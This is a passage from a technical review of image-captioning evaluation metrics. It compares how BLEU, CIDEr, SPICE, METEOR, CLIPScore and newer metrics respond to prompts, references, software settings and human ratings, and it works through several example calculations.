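A general-purpose model can write in many styles, so its score also depends on the prompt. Sarto and colleagues changed only the prompt, comparing "Briefly describe the image" with each model's default, such as "What is the content of the image?" Switching from the short prompt to the default lengthened IDEFICS-3's captions from 14 words to 124 and lowered its CIDEr score from 62.2 to 8.3. InstructBLIP's CIDEr score fell fiftyfold, but its METEOR score fell only from 31.8 to 25.0, so most of the apparent collapse depends on the choice of metric.

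Researchers can also put example images and their captions in the prompt. dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2025), in *What do vision-language models see in the context?*, tested seven models this way on COCO, Flickr30k and nocaps. For each test image, they used the most similar images from COCO's training set, with their captions, as examples. As the number of examples increased, CIDEr-D scores rose for models trained on documents mixing several images with text and fell for models trained on single image-caption pairs. LLaVA-1.5's score fell to zero with eight or more examples.

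The researchers then blacked out the pictures in the examples and kept the captions. Most models scored about the same, and both versions of InstructBLIP scored higher on Flickr30k and nocaps. The models were evidently learning from the captions rather than from how the captions related to the pictures. This is weaker evidence about style than the experiment by Kornblith and colleagues, who chose their captions at random, because the captions here described pictures similar to the test image and could also suggest what was in it.

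Adding examples to the prompt may make captions less accurate. *Unveiling Effective In-Context Configurations for Image Captioning* (2025) tested prompts with 4 to 32 examples. More examples made the wording more coherent, but the captions matched the images less well and contained more invented details. When the example captions were poor, adding more also lowered CIDEr. In remote sensing, however, *Multilingual Training-Free Remote Sensing Image Captioning* (2025) reports steady gains from giving a language model more examples and more captions of similar images.

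The wording around the examples affects some models' scores but not others'. Dos Santos and colleagues compared a plain template with a longer one that included the phrase "I am an intelligent image captioning bot". OpenFlamingo always scored higher with the plain template. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow written requests, scored about the same with both.

The instruction-tuned version of Idefics2 scored much higher than the original when the prompt contained no examples, but about 20 points lower when the prompt contained many.

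*Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) found an even larger effect of the prompt. It tested MimIC and HiFICL, two ways of adapting a model to do a task without examples. With no examples in the prompt, LLaVA scored about 135 on CIDEr with either method. One example reduced both scores to below 5, and adding more didn't help. The adapted models, the 1,000 COCO images and the order of the examples stayed the same. On Idefics2, however, MimIC's score stayed within about 3 points of its score without examples, unless the example captions belonged to the wrong images.

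Fine-tuning a model on a dataset's captions teaches it their length and phrasing as well as their content. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Remote Sensing Image Captions Beyond Metric Biases* that this explains much of the advantage of fine-tuned models in remote sensing. On Sydney-Captions, the fine-tuned model Falcon scored higher than Qwen3-VL, a general model without such training, on reference-based metrics. But Qwen3-VL was highly competitive on a metric that generates an image from each caption and compares it with the original.

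Falcon and Qwen3-VL were scored on the same images and references, but they differ in much more than fine-tuning. A cleaner test would score one model before and after fine-tuning, using both the original references from its training dataset and new references written in a different style. If scores rose only with the original references, the model would have learned mainly how those annotators write.

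### Software

Two research groups can use the same captions and references and still report different BLEU scores, because BLEU has settings that users can change and depends on how the software splits text into words. Suppose a program writes "a black-and-white dog" and the reference is "a black and white dog". Software that splits hyphenated words gives the caption a BLEU-2 score of 1, while software that keeps them whole gives it 0 because no pair of adjacent words matches.

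González-Chávez, Ruiz and colleagues (2022), in *Are metrics measuring what they should?*, describe how Matt Post released SacreBLEU after finding that translation papers were using different settings and ways of splitting text. SacreBLEU takes ordinary text, splits it in a fixed way, and prints the settings, the number of references and the software version. METEOR also has adjustable settings, and captioning has no agreed standard for them.

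The choice of tokenizer, the program that splits captions into words, usually makes little difference to scores averaged over a whole dataset. Chan and colleagues used one tokenizer for their paper and a faster one for their released code, and found that the difference in scores was negligible or very small in most cases.

Other steps in the software can affect scores more. In the experiment with MimIC and HiFICL, the scoring program cut each output at the first word on a list of stop words. Some of HiFICL's outputs on Idefics2 began with a formatting marker that contained one of those words, so nothing remained to score. This happened to 130 of 1,000 captions with four examples in the prompt, and to 160 when the examples had the wrong captions. An empty caption gets a score of 0 even if the model wrote a good description after the marker.

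CIDEr scores for held-out human captions can differ widely even on the same dataset. On COCO, Chan and colleagues report 78.8, Sarto and colleagues report 87.6, and Kasai and colleagues, who used only 500 images, report 111.5. The difference of almost 33 points between the lowest and highest scores is larger than many of the differences between captioning programs. The choice of images, the rarity weights and the software could all contribute, but the papers don't include enough detail to separate their effects.

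Training adds random variation too. *HIMEC* reports CIDEr scores of 143.4, 143.0 and 142.0 for the same program trained three times with different random starting values. A simpler version of the program varied more, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. A lead of one or two points on a single training run may therefore be due to chance.

### Are some datasets really harder?

A lower score can also mean that a program describes the images less well. The held-out human score helps to identify these cases. Up-Down's CIDEr score on nocaps was less than half its score on COCO, while the human score was almost the same on both. If the drop came only from references that were more varied or uneven in length, the human score should have fallen too.

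Nocaps was harder for Up-Down because Up-Down was trained on COCO's captions, so it isn't necessarily harder for other programs. Up-Down would probably also do poorly on satellite photographs, while a program trained on UCM-Captions has already been trained on many almost identical photographs and captions before the test. Some remote-sensing images also contain little to describe. *Semantic-Spatial Feature Fusion* mentions RSICD's pictures of bare land, desert and meadow, which have almost no recognisable objects.

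When comparing datasets, it is safer to report a program's score and the human score side by side than to divide one by the other. Up-Down gets 136% of the human score on COCO and 63% on nocaps, but these percentages also depend on how varied the references are. More varied references lower the human score more than the highest possible score. If the average similarity between many references dropped from 0.50 to 0.25, an ideal program would go from 141% of the human CIDEr score to 200% without writing better captions.

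### What to report with a score

A fair comparison between datasets needs at least the following information:

- The number of references per image, and how many of them are different. For BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L, researchers can also draw the same number of references at random from each dataset. Sarto and colleagues left out the human BLEU score altogether because it is so sensitive to this number.
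- The held-out human score, calculated with the same software and the same number of references as the program's score. If a program normally gets five references and a human caption only four, the program should be scored against four as well.
- The average length of the candidates and of the references, and how much the lengths vary. If a model writes long captions, a score for captions of matched length shows how much of the loss comes from the length penalty.
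- The source of CIDEr's rarity weights, including the number of images. Using one fixed set of weights makes it possible to compare scores on different subsets of the same dataset.
- The version of each metric, the software and its settings, and any changes to the captions before scoring. Reporting the number of empty captions would have revealed the problem with the formatting marker at once.

For current models, readers also need the exact prompt, the number and source of any examples, and whether the model has trained on captions from the dataset. The program in *Adjudicated Captioning* (2026) doesn't train on matched images and captions. The paper lists the scores of programs trained on such pairs in a separate group and marks them as not comparable with its own.

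Researchers can check their scoring software by running it on a model that someone else has released and comparing the result with the published score. *HIMEC* did this with a competing model and got the same CIDEr score. A different score would have meant that the scoring needed attention before any models were compared.

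## How well do the scores agree with human judgement?

A carefully calculated score can still be a poor guide to caption quality, so researchers test a metric by comparing its scores with people's ratings of the same captions. They usually report the result as a correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no relationship and −1 if higher scores always go with lower ratings.

### Single captions and whole systems

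Caption-level correlation compares each caption's score with its rating, and it matters to someone looking for a program's worst captions. Someone choosing between two programs needs a metric with high system-level correlation, which compares each program's average score with its average rating.

The two correlations can differ widely because averaging removes some errors but not others. We can think of a score as having three parts:

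score = quality + bias for or against the program + random error

Suppose people rate program A's captions 3.8 on average and program B's 4.0, and the metric's random error on each caption is typically about 1 point. For a single caption, this error is much larger than the 0.2 difference between the programs. Over 1,000 captions, the error in each program's average shrinks to about 0.03 (1 ÷ √1,000), so B almost always gets the higher average score. System-level agreement is then high even though caption-level agreement is low.

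Suppose the metric also gives each of A's captions an extra 0.3 because A writes in the style of the references. A's average rises to 4.1, and A comes first no matter how many images the researchers use. The bonus hardly changes the caption-level correlation, because the quality of single captions varies by much more than 0.3.

### The 2015 COCO competition

Anderson and colleagues calculated system-level correlations between metric scores and human judgements across the 15 programs in the 2015 COCO competition and the human captions, using 1,000 images with 40 references each. People had judged how often each entry's captions were at least as good as a human caption, how often they could pass for one, and how often they were similar to a human description. They had also rated the captions' correctness and detail from 1 to 5.

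| Metric | As good as human | Passes as human | Correctness | Detail | Similar to human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.72 | −0.54 | 0.44 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.58 | −0.63 | 0.30 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.65 | −0.55 | 0.38 |
| METEOR | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.86 | −0.10 | 0.74 |
| CIDEr | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.81 | −0.21 | 0.65 |
| SPICE | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.97 |

BLEU-4 scores were almost unrelated to human ratings of overall quality, while SPICE scores correlated strongly with them. The metrics differed much less on correctness, where even BLEU-4 had a correlation of 0.58, and most on detail. Entries with more detailed captions tended to get lower BLEU-4 scores, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). This is consistent with generic references lowering the scores of specific captions.

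CIDEr's correlation with detail was also negative, but not statistically significant (p = 0.43). Anderson and colleagues conclude that only SPICE rewards detail, but the evidence is limited because SPICE's correlation of 0.46 also falls short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07).

With only 16 entries, all of these figures are imprecise. For correlation with the first measure of quality, a standard approximation gives these 95% ranges:

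- SPICE: 0.68 to 0.96
- CIDEr: −0.08 to 0.76
- BLEU-4: −0.46 to 0.53

One unusual entry can strongly affect a correlation based on so few points. The human captions could have had this effect, because people rated them best and SPICE was the only metric to rank them first. But SPICE was also the only metric to pick out the five programs that people rated highest, so its advantage doesn't depend entirely on the human captions. The advantage doesn't depend much on synonyms either, since a version of SPICE that required exact words still had a correlation of 0.84.

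These programs are more than a decade old, and SPICE no longer ranked human captions first once later programs were included in the comparison. The 2015 correlations also come from scores that used 40 reference captions per image, while most papers report scores that use five.

### Agreement on single captions

SPICE's lead almost disappears at the caption level. Anderson and colleagues used ratings from Flickr8k, in which three experts judged each of 5,822 captions. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau (τ), which compares the order of every possible pair of captions:

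τ = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs in the opposite order

SPICE had a correlation of 0.45 with human judgement, CIDEr 0.44, METEOR 0.42 and BLEU-4 only 0.14. The correlation between human raters was 0.73. Leaving ties aside, a correlation of 0.44 means that the metric and the raters put 72% of pairs in the same order, and 0.14 means 57%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

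Many of these pairs contain captions of two different images, which probably lowers the correlation for any metric that uses references. People describe the cow in many ways but all describe the red bus alike, so a correct caption of the cow may score lower than a flawed caption of the bus. The metric then ranks that pair incorrectly, even if it would rank several captions of the cow correctly.

Berger and colleagues made a much broader comparison in 2025. They tested 20 metrics on seven datasets, five of which contain ratings that they could correlate with the scores. The table gives some of the results, multiplied by 100. Polos is a newer metric trained on human ratings, and BLIP2Score compares the caption with the image.

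| Metric | Flickr8k-Expert | Flickr8k-CF | Composite | THumB | Polaris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 30.8 | 16.9 | 30.6 | 10.4 | 46.2 |
| CIDEr | 43.9 | 24.6 | 37.5 | 22.4 | 52.1 |
| SPICE | 44.9 | 24.4 | 40.4 | 21.0 | 50.9 |
| Polos | 56.4 | 37.8 | 58.0 | 43.4 | 57.8 |
| BLIP2Score | 52.5 | 36.7 | 61.5 | 44.9 | 53.7 |

CIDEr and SPICE agree with human judgement about equally well on every dataset, and both newer metrics agree better. The gap varies a lot between datasets. BLIP2Score's correlation is twice CIDEr's on THumB but only slightly higher on Polaris.

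The columns aren't comparable with one another because Berger and colleagues used different types of correlation for different datasets. The datasets also differ in their range of caption quality. Flickr8k-Expert contains many captions written for other pictures, and a metric can easily give those a low score. THumB, the set of ratings by Kasai and colleagues, contains only captions written for the right picture. Distinguishing between reasonable captions is harder, and closer to what researchers need when they compare good captioning programs.

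The two studies give almost the same results for CIDEr and SPICE on the Flickr8k expert ratings, but very different ones for BLEU-4 (0.14 and 0.31). Neither paper explains the difference, but a likely cause is that many single captions share no four-word sequence with any reference. Software can score these captions as exactly zero or replace the zero with a tiny number, and this choice changes how the captions rank.

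### Why does CIDEr get a negative weight?

Berger and colleagues also selected nine metrics and combined them into one, called EnsembEval. They scaled all the scores to between 0 and 1, then used linear regression to find the weights that best predicted the human ratings in the training part of Polaris. Polos got the largest weight (0.55), followed by BLIP2Score (0.40), while CIDEr got a negative weight (−0.15).

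CIDEr on its own correlates positively with the ratings in all five datasets, so its negative weight doesn't necessarily mean that a higher CIDEr score is a bad sign. Berger and colleagues think the negative weights probably compensate for overlap between similar metrics. They point to a group of four closely related metrics, in which Polos, BLIP2Score and PACScore have positive weights and RefCLIPScore has a weight of −0.17.

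A calculation with two metrics shows how this can happen. If the metrics and the ratings all have the same spread, the second metric's weight is:

weight of metric 2 = (r₂ − r₁ × r₁₂) ÷ (1 − r₁₂²)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two metrics' correlations with the ratings, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. Suppose r₁ is 0.6, r₂ is 0.4 and r₁₂ is 0.8. The second metric's weight is then (0.4 − 0.48) ÷ 0.36 = −0.22, even though its correlation with the ratings is positive. The first metric already contains most of the second's useful information, and subtracting a little of the second cancels some of the errors they share.

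EnsembEval had the highest correlation on all five datasets, but its lead over the best single metric was only 0.2 to 2.1 points. Berger and colleagues also tried combining just the five common metrics. On Polaris, that combination reached 52.3, compared with 52.1 for CIDEr alone, and on Flickr8k-Expert it did slightly worse than SPICE. Papers often report all five, but the metrics overlap so much that the full set gives little more information about quality than the best one alone.

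### Do ties explain SPICE's drop?

On PASCAL-50S, a metric has to choose which of two captions people found more similar to the references. SPICE was the best metric in 2016 at choosing between two machine captions, but the worst in the later comparison:

| Metric | Anderson and colleagues, 2016 | Berger and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 60.1% | 59.8% |
| ROUGE-L | 60.3% | 60.3% |
| METEOR | 66.8% | 65.3% |
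| CIDEr | 64.6% | 64.9% |
| SPICE | 68.2% | 49.5% |

The treatment of ties may be responsible. Anderson and colleagues counted a metric as correct if it gave the preferred caption "an equal or higher score". Berger and colleagues describe the test as requiring a higher score, so a tie would presumably count as wrong.

SPICE can easily produce ties because it is calculated from a few counts. If the merged references contain 20 statements, any two captions that each make three statements and match one of them both score 2/23. Two captions that match nothing both score 0, however different they are. CIDEr combines many rarity weights, so it seldom gives two different sentences the same score.

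If ties account for the whole drop, SPICE tied on 18.7% of the machine pairs, ranked 49.5% correctly and ranked 31.8% incorrectly. Counting each tie as half correct, the expected result of a random guess, would put its accuracy at about 59%. That is below CIDEr and METEOR, so SPICE's first place in 2016 would have come from how ties were scored.

BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L can also produce ties, yet their accuracy hardly changed, which counts against this explanation. They probably tie less often than SPICE, but neither paper reports the number of ties. Differences in the SPICE software could also have contributed. Until someone counts the ties, neither 68.2% nor 49.5% is a reliable measure of how well SPICE separates machine captions.

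### What did the raters judge?

All of these results treat human ratings as the standard, but the raters were answering different questions. The appendix by Berger and colleagues gives the instructions for most of the datasets:

| Dataset | Captions | What people judged |
|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k-Expert | Human, nearly all written for other images | How many errors there are and how serious, from 1 to 4 |
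| Flickr8k-CF | Human, many written for other images | Whether the caption is a good enough description |
| Composite | Human and machine | How closely the caption relates to the image, from 1 to 5 |
| THumB | Human and machine | Truth and coverage, with penalties for poor writing |
| Polaris | Machine | Fluency, relevance and descriptiveness in one rating, from 1 to 5 |
| PASCAL-50S | Pairs, human and machine | Which caption is more similar to a reference, without seeing the image |

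In Flickr8k-Expert, a caption gets the top rating if everything it mentions is in the picture. "A cow is standing in a field" would get 4 out of 4 even though it leaves out the horns and the hair. The instructions for Flickr8k-CF explicitly state that a caption need not describe everything. A high correlation on these datasets is evidence that a metric can detect wrong captions, but provides little evidence about whether it rewards thorough ones.

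For Composite, people also rated how thoroughly each caption covered the image, but Berger and colleagues used only the correctness ratings because earlier studies had done so. The ratings normally used therefore leave out coverage for three of the five datasets, and those for a fourth, Polaris, combine it with other qualities.

Raters also follow different rules about false details. The Polaris instructions recommend 3 out of 5 for a caption that describes a skateboarder in a helmet "with a dog behind him" when there is no dog, because the rest of the caption is accurate and fluent. The guidelines for *CapArena*, which compares long captions, tell annotators to penalize invented objects heavily. A metric that agrees with one group of raters on such captions may disagree with the other.

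PASCAL-50S tests caption quality less directly, because its raters judged how similar captions were to a reference, which is also what CIDEr measures. Anderson and colleagues note that this method may add noise if the references vary in quality, and that nobody had studied how it differs from rating captions against images.

The seventh dataset, Reformulations, tests truth more directly. People corrected the errors in machine captions of 1,405 images, and a metric is right if it gives the corrected version a higher score than the original. BLEU-4 was right for 49.8% of the pairs and CIDEr for 54.3%, so neither did much better than guessing. SPICE was right for 67.6%, METEOR for 66.3% and the image-based CLIPScore for 80.8%. Many corrections probably change only a word or two, and if the references don't use the new words, the correction doesn't raise the score of a metric that counts matches.

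### Readers who cannot see the image

Most raters can see the picture, unlike many of the people who depend on image descriptions. *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (2022) reports experiments with blind and low-vision participants in which a description's value depended on where the image appeared. A photograph of a cow may need one description in an article about breeds and another in an article about farmland. COCO's writers described each image without any such context, so scores based on their captions can't take context into account.

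In a 2024 paper, Kapur and Kreiss argued that reference-based metrics are biased against the preferences of blind and low-vision readers. If so, the usual correlations with human judgement, which come mainly from sighted raters, would overstate how well the metrics reflect those readers' preferences.

*ContextRef* (2023) cites evidence that hiding the picture from sighted raters doesn't bring their ratings closer to those of blind readers. Ratings from sighted people agreed slightly better with those of blind and low-vision participants when the sighted raters had seen the image. Raters who haven't seen the image also can't tell whether a description is true.

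Blind and low-vision readers may also care about qualities that the standard datasets leave out. *Can LVLMs and Automatic Metrics Capture Underlying Preferences of Blind and Low-Vision...* (An, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied descriptions meant to help people find their way. Eight blind and low-vision users judged the output of six models on criteria that included fear, sufficiency, conciseness and whether they could act on the description. Someone crossing a road has different needs from someone browsing photographs, so these preferences may not apply to ordinary captions. Eight people are too few to represent blind and low-vision readers in general.

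In a 2026 study, Kapur and colleagues asked participants which description they would prefer to receive if they couldn't see the picture. Participants preferred added details over extra words.

The instructions may have influenced the result. Because raters often use length as a shortcut when judging other qualities, Kapur and colleagues warned participants that a long description might contain less information than a short one, and asked them to take this into account. The study is therefore good evidence that people value added detail when they pay attention to it, but weaker evidence about how they would choose without a reminder.

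A second study asked people which description was more specific, whereas the first had asked which was better. Descriptions judged more specific were also more likely to be preferred in the first study, even after the researchers accounted for length. But the correlation between the choices in the two studies was only 0.21, so people's preferences depended on much more than specificity.

These results don't support using length as a substitute for specificity. When Kapur and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be as concise as possible, its descriptions became shorter but slightly better at identifying the right image. Descriptions written under a 200-character limit were less specific than the concise ones, even at the same length. Only the original human captions became more specific as they got longer.

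### Long captions by newer models

*CapArena* tested whether metrics agree with people about the long captions that general-purpose models write. Annotators first rated single captions from 1 to 5, but their ratings were too inconsistent because most captions covered the main content. The study then switched to comparing pairs of captions and collected 6,522 judgements. The images came from DOCCI, so each had a single reference caption.

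The annotators could choose either caption or call a tie. The first three columns of this table show how often each metric's scores matched their choice. The easiest pairs came from models far apart in the human ranking, and the hardest from models close together. The last column is the rank correlation between each metric's ranking of the models and the human ranking.

| Metric or judge | All pairs | Easiest pairs | Hardest pairs | Ranking of models |
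|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another annotator | 68.3% | 81.0% | 62.0% | |
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 74.0% | 55.7% | 0.93 |
| Choosing the longer caption | 58.5% | 67.2% | 52.1% | 0.71 |
| METEOR | 57.6% | 65.7% | 53.0% | 0.79 |
| BLEU-4 | 47.4% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 0.42 |
| SPICE | 41.7% | 44.1% | 38.7% | 0.28 |
| CIDEr | 38.4% | 37.8% | 38.7% | −0.28 |

Simply choosing the longer caption agreed with people more often than BLEU-4, SPICE or CIDEr did, even though annotators were told in their guidelines that longer captions are not inherently better. Longer captions may have won because they contained more information, or because length influenced the annotators despite the instructions.

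CIDEr's ranking of the models had a weak negative correlation with the human ranking (−0.28), but with only 14 models this could easily be due to chance. Its results on single pairs are more informative. CIDEr did no better on the easiest pairs than on the hardest, while all the others in the table did. It could not reliably distinguish even a strong model's captions from a weak model's.

*CapArena* attributes this to the many ways of wording a long caption, which make matching n-grams rare. CIDEr's length penalty probably also contributes. With only one reference per image, CIDEr has no consensus to measure, so its score depends on how closely a caption follows one person's wording.

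METEOR shows why caption-level and system-level results can diverge. On single pairs of captions, it agreed with people almost as often as GPT-4o did, but its ranking of the models was clearly worse. Each model's share of wins according to the metric differed from its share according to people by an average of 8.2 percentage points for METEOR and 4.4 for GPT-4o. METEOR's mistakes tended to favour the same models, so they did not cancel out. GPT-4o's mistakes were more evenly spread, although it was also one of the models being compared and might favour captions like its own.

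Even the human annotators chose differently on almost a third of the pairs. The researchers examined such disagreements and found that they usually came from different views about which parts of the picture a caption should emphasise, not from mistakes. People who write reference captions differ in the same way.

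## Do newer metrics escape the dependence on references?

BLEU, CIDEr and SPICE lower a caption's score when its wording or details differ from those in the references. Newer metrics are designed to avoid this in four ways. Some compare meanings instead of exact words, and some compare the caption with the picture. Others compare a whole set of a program's captions with a set of human ones, and still others test how many questions about the picture a reader could answer from the caption alone.

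### Matching meaning instead of words

A language model can turn a word or sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A metric can then calculate the cosine between two embeddings, as CIDEr does with its weighted counts. BERTScore matches each word in the candidate with the most similar word in the reference, and vice versa. MPNetScore, which Berger and colleagues tested, uses one embedding per sentence.

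Suppose the candidate is "a german shepherd catching a red frisbee" and the only reference is "a dog catching a frisbee". With exact matching, the candidate's precision is 4/7 = 0.57. With embeddings, "shepherd" might have a similarity of 0.8 with "dog", while "german" and "red" have no close counterpart and get 0.3 each. The average is then 5.4/7 = 0.77. "Shepherd" now lowers the score only slightly, but "red" still lowers it more. "Blue" would lower it about as much as "red", because the reference doesn't mention the frisbee's colour.

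Sarto and colleagues also describe CLAIR, which prompts a language model to rate how well the candidate caption fits the references, without showing it the picture. If the references say only "dog", the model may accept "German shepherd" because it is a kind of dog, but the same reasoning would allow "beagle" even when the picture shows a German shepherd.

Matching meaning works well when people have also judged similarity to the references. On PASCAL-50S, MPNetScore agreed with people on 79.0% of the pairs of machine captions, compared with 64.9% for CIDEr. It was less accurate on Reformulations, the dataset of corrected captions, where it was right for 72.7% of pairs, better than SPICE but worse than the image-based CLIPScore.

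In the comparison by Sarto and colleagues, CLAIR correlated better with human ratings than CIDEr on the Composite dataset (0.61 against 0.38) but was slightly less accurate on PASCAL-50S. CLAIR's judge was GPT-3.5, so a current model would probably do better. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) warn in *CapProbe* that scores from language-model judges vary from run to run and tend to favour long or fluent text.

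### Comparing the caption with the picture

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, dropped the references and used CLIP to compare the caption with the picture. CLIP learned from 400 million images and captions from the web. It turns an image into one embedding and a text into another, and its training raised the cosine for matching pairs and lowered it for mismatched ones. The metric is:

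CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cosine of caption and image, 0)

Hessel and colleagues observed cosines from about 0 to 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 spreads the scores over roughly 0 to 1. A cosine of 0.30 becomes a score of 0.75. The score for a test set is the average of its captions' scores.

RefCLIPScore brings the references back. It is the harmonic mean of CLIPScore and s, the highest cosine between the candidate and any reference:

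RefCLIPScore = 2 × CLIPScore × s ÷ (CLIPScore + s)

If CLIPScore is 0.75 and the reference most similar to the candidate has a similarity of s = 0.9, the result is 0.82. If the most similar reference has only s = 0.6, the result falls to 0.67, even if the caption is true.

Polos also uses both the picture and the references, but it learned from about 131,000 human ratings how to combine them. Even so, Polos gave a low score to the accurate caption about the blanket, while BLIP2Score, which uses only the picture, gave it a high score.

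CLIPScore is most useful where good references don't exist. Hessel and colleagues tested it on 2,800 ratings of alt-text from Twitter, using the text of each tweet as the reference for the other metrics. CLIPScore had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings. The best text-only metric had a correlation of 0.15, lower than that of the alt-text's length alone (0.25).

The researchers also tested whether CLIP had merely memorised familiar images. Three of them chose the more accurate of two programs' captions for each of 250 personal photographs that had never been online. CLIPScore agreed with the majority for 86% of the photographs, but the raters preferred one program 81% of the time, so always choosing that program would have matched them almost as often.

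References can still help to catch mistakes. The FOIL dataset pairs COCO captions with copies in which one noun is wrong, such as "bicycle" instead of "motorcycle". Hessel and colleagues measured how often each metric gave the correct caption the higher score:

| Metric | One reference | Four references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 66.5% | 82.6% |
| SPICE | 75.5% | 86.1% |
| CIDEr | 82.5% | 90.6% |
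| BERTScore | 88.6% | 92.1% |
| CLIPScore (uses no references) | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| RefCLIPScore | 91.0% | 92.6% |

CLIPScore did better than CIDEr with one reference but worse than CIDEr with four. The test favors metrics that use references, because the reference captions often contain the correct noun.

### What image-based metrics miss

CLIPScore can be high for a badly written caption. In *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics*, Ahmadi and Agrawal (2023) found that CLIPScore and PACScore, a metric based on a further-trained version of CLIP, often fail to reflect sentence structure and depend more on the number and size of the objects mentioned. This becomes a serious problem when a captioning model is trained to raise its score. When Cho and colleagues used CLIP alone as the reward, their model produced garbled captions.

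The image-based metrics that Ahmadi and Agrawal tested also often failed to distinguish a correct caption from a slightly incorrect one, and all of them handled negation poorly. *Distribution Aware Metrics for Conditional Natural Language Generation* (Chan, Ni and colleagues, 2022) notes that CLIP has known problems with counting, spatial relations and linking attributes to the right objects.

CLIPScore, which doesn't use references, can miss information that matters when it isn't in the picture. Hessel and colleagues used 2,100 human judgments of captions that two programs had written for New York Times photographs. People saw each photograph with its published caption and chose the program's caption that was closer to the published one. METEOR matched their choices 93% of the time, BLEU-4 91% and CLIPScore only 65%. The test favours metrics that use references, because people judged the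 captions by their closeness to the published one. But the picture sometimes lacked the information needed to make the same choice. For one photograph of a room, CLIPScore gave the higher score to "The dining room at Elle Decor", while people preferred a caption that mentioned the Junior League of New York. The League had organised the house tour in the story, but nothing in the picture indicated the tour.

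Long captions cause a different problem for CLIPScore, because CLIP can process at most 77 tokens, which are words or parts of words. Sarto and colleagues conclude that metrics of this kind remain reliable for long captions. When they switched from a brief prompt to an ordinary one, InstructBLIP's CIDEr score fell sharply, but its CLIPScore rose from 0.786 to 0.828. IDEFICS-3's captions grew from 14 words to 124, and its CLIPScore fell only from 0.801 to 0.777. However, more than a third of a 124-word caption can't affect its CLIPScore.

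Human ratings suggest that these stable scores aren't very accurate. *SPECS* (2025) compares metrics with human ratings of detailed captions, five for each of 100 images. CLIPScore had a correlation of 0.22 with the ratings, lower than BLEU-4 (0.34) and METEOR (0.36). CIDEr's was the lowest, at 0.05.

CLIPScore also depends indirectly on human captions. CLIP learned to match text with pictures from captions that people had put on the web, and Sarto and colleagues note that these captions often lack detail and correct grammar. Users no longer need five references for each test image, but the score still reflects how people caption pictures online.

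### Rewarding each correct detail

*SPECS* proposes a version of CLIPScore for long captions. Its model reads up to 248 tokens and was trained on 1.2 million images with detailed machine-written captions. A program cut these captions into phrases that each add at least one detail. Training raised the cosine similarity between image and caption when a correct phrase was added to a partial caption, and lowered it when the added phrase came from another image's caption.

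In one example, which shows a cat lying under a fringed blanket, mentioning the fringe should raise the score slightly, and calling the blanket a jumper should lower it. On a separate dataset, adding a correct detail raised the cosine 95.4% of the time, compared with 62.6% for ordinary CLIP. Adding a wrong detail lowered it 90.4% of the time, compared with 68.3% for CLIP. However, the wrong details were fairly easy to recognise because they came from unrelated captions.

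On the 100 images with human ratings, the correlation with those ratings rose from 0.22 for CLIPScore to 0.52. FLEUR, a judge based on an open model that takes the image as input, reached 0.42 and needed over 200 times as much computation. A judge based on GPT-4o did better than both, at 0.66.

The extra training also damaged the model's ability to match images with long captions. It picked the right long caption for an image 0.3% of the time, while another long-text version of CLIP succeeded 79.2% of the time. Some captions had a high cosine with many images. *SPECS* argues that this doesn't make the metric less valuable. That may be true for comparing captions of the right picture, as the human ratings did, but a caption of the wrong picture could get a high score.

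### Comparing sets of captions

The metrics discussed so far score one caption at a time, which favours programs that always write the most typical one. Chan, Ni and colleagues describe a COCO image of a woman at a table and a man in a kitchen. Different caption writers mentioned her red robe, his jeans, his cooking or where both were looking. A leading program mentioned only the woman, the man and the kitchen, and when the researchers asked it for ten captions, it wrote the same sentence ten times.

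The researchers therefore have a program write several captions and compare the whole set with the references. Their triangle-rank metrics work as follows:

1. Form every possible triangle from two captions in one set and one caption in the other.
2. Measure the length of each side with an existing metric, such as METEOR or CIDEr, so that similar captions are close together.
3. Record whether the side between the two captions from the same set is the shortest, the middle one or the longest.
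4. Calculate how far the three results are from being equally common.

If S, M and L are the shares of triangles in which that side is shortest, middle and longest, the score is:

Q = |S − 1/3| + |M − 1/3| + |L − 1/3|

A score of 0 means that the three cases are equally common, as they should be on average if both sets come from the same source. The highest possible score is 4/3. Suppose there are two human captions, and two programs write two captions each. These are invented distances:

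| Pair of captions | Repetitive program | Varied program |
|---|---|---|
| The two human captions | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The program's two captions | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Program's first, human first | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Program's first, human second | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Program's second, human first | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Program's second, human second | 0.60 | 0.88 |

Each program has four triangles. For the repetitive program, the side between its own captions is the shortest in two triangles, and the side between the human captions is the longest in the other two, so Q is 1/6 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 0.67. For the varied program, the side between two captions from the same set is shortest once, middle twice and longest once, so Q is 1/12 + 1/6 + 1/12 = 0.33. Q can't be lower than this with only four triangles, so real comparisons need more captions.

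When Chan, Ni and colleagues used one caption per image, none of the five standard metrics they tested reliably distinguished the captions of two COCO programs from human captions. Collecting several captions per image made the differences clearer, and the triangle method made them clearer still. For one video captioning program, the triangle method increased METEOR's sensitivity by 162% and CIDEr's by 49%. It showed no significant difference between two sets of human captions.

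It also changed the ranking of two programs, VLP and CLIPCap. VLP scored higher on ordinary METEOR. On the triangle version, VLP scored higher when the programs stuck to their most probable words, but CLIPCap did when they chose from a wider range of words. VLP's captions got worse faster as they became more varied.

The extra calculation takes little time. With five references and ten candidates per COCO image, the triangle method increased METEOR's running time from 2.3 to 4.2 minutes and CIDEr's from 5.1 to 6.9. The program also has to generate ten captions per image instead of one.

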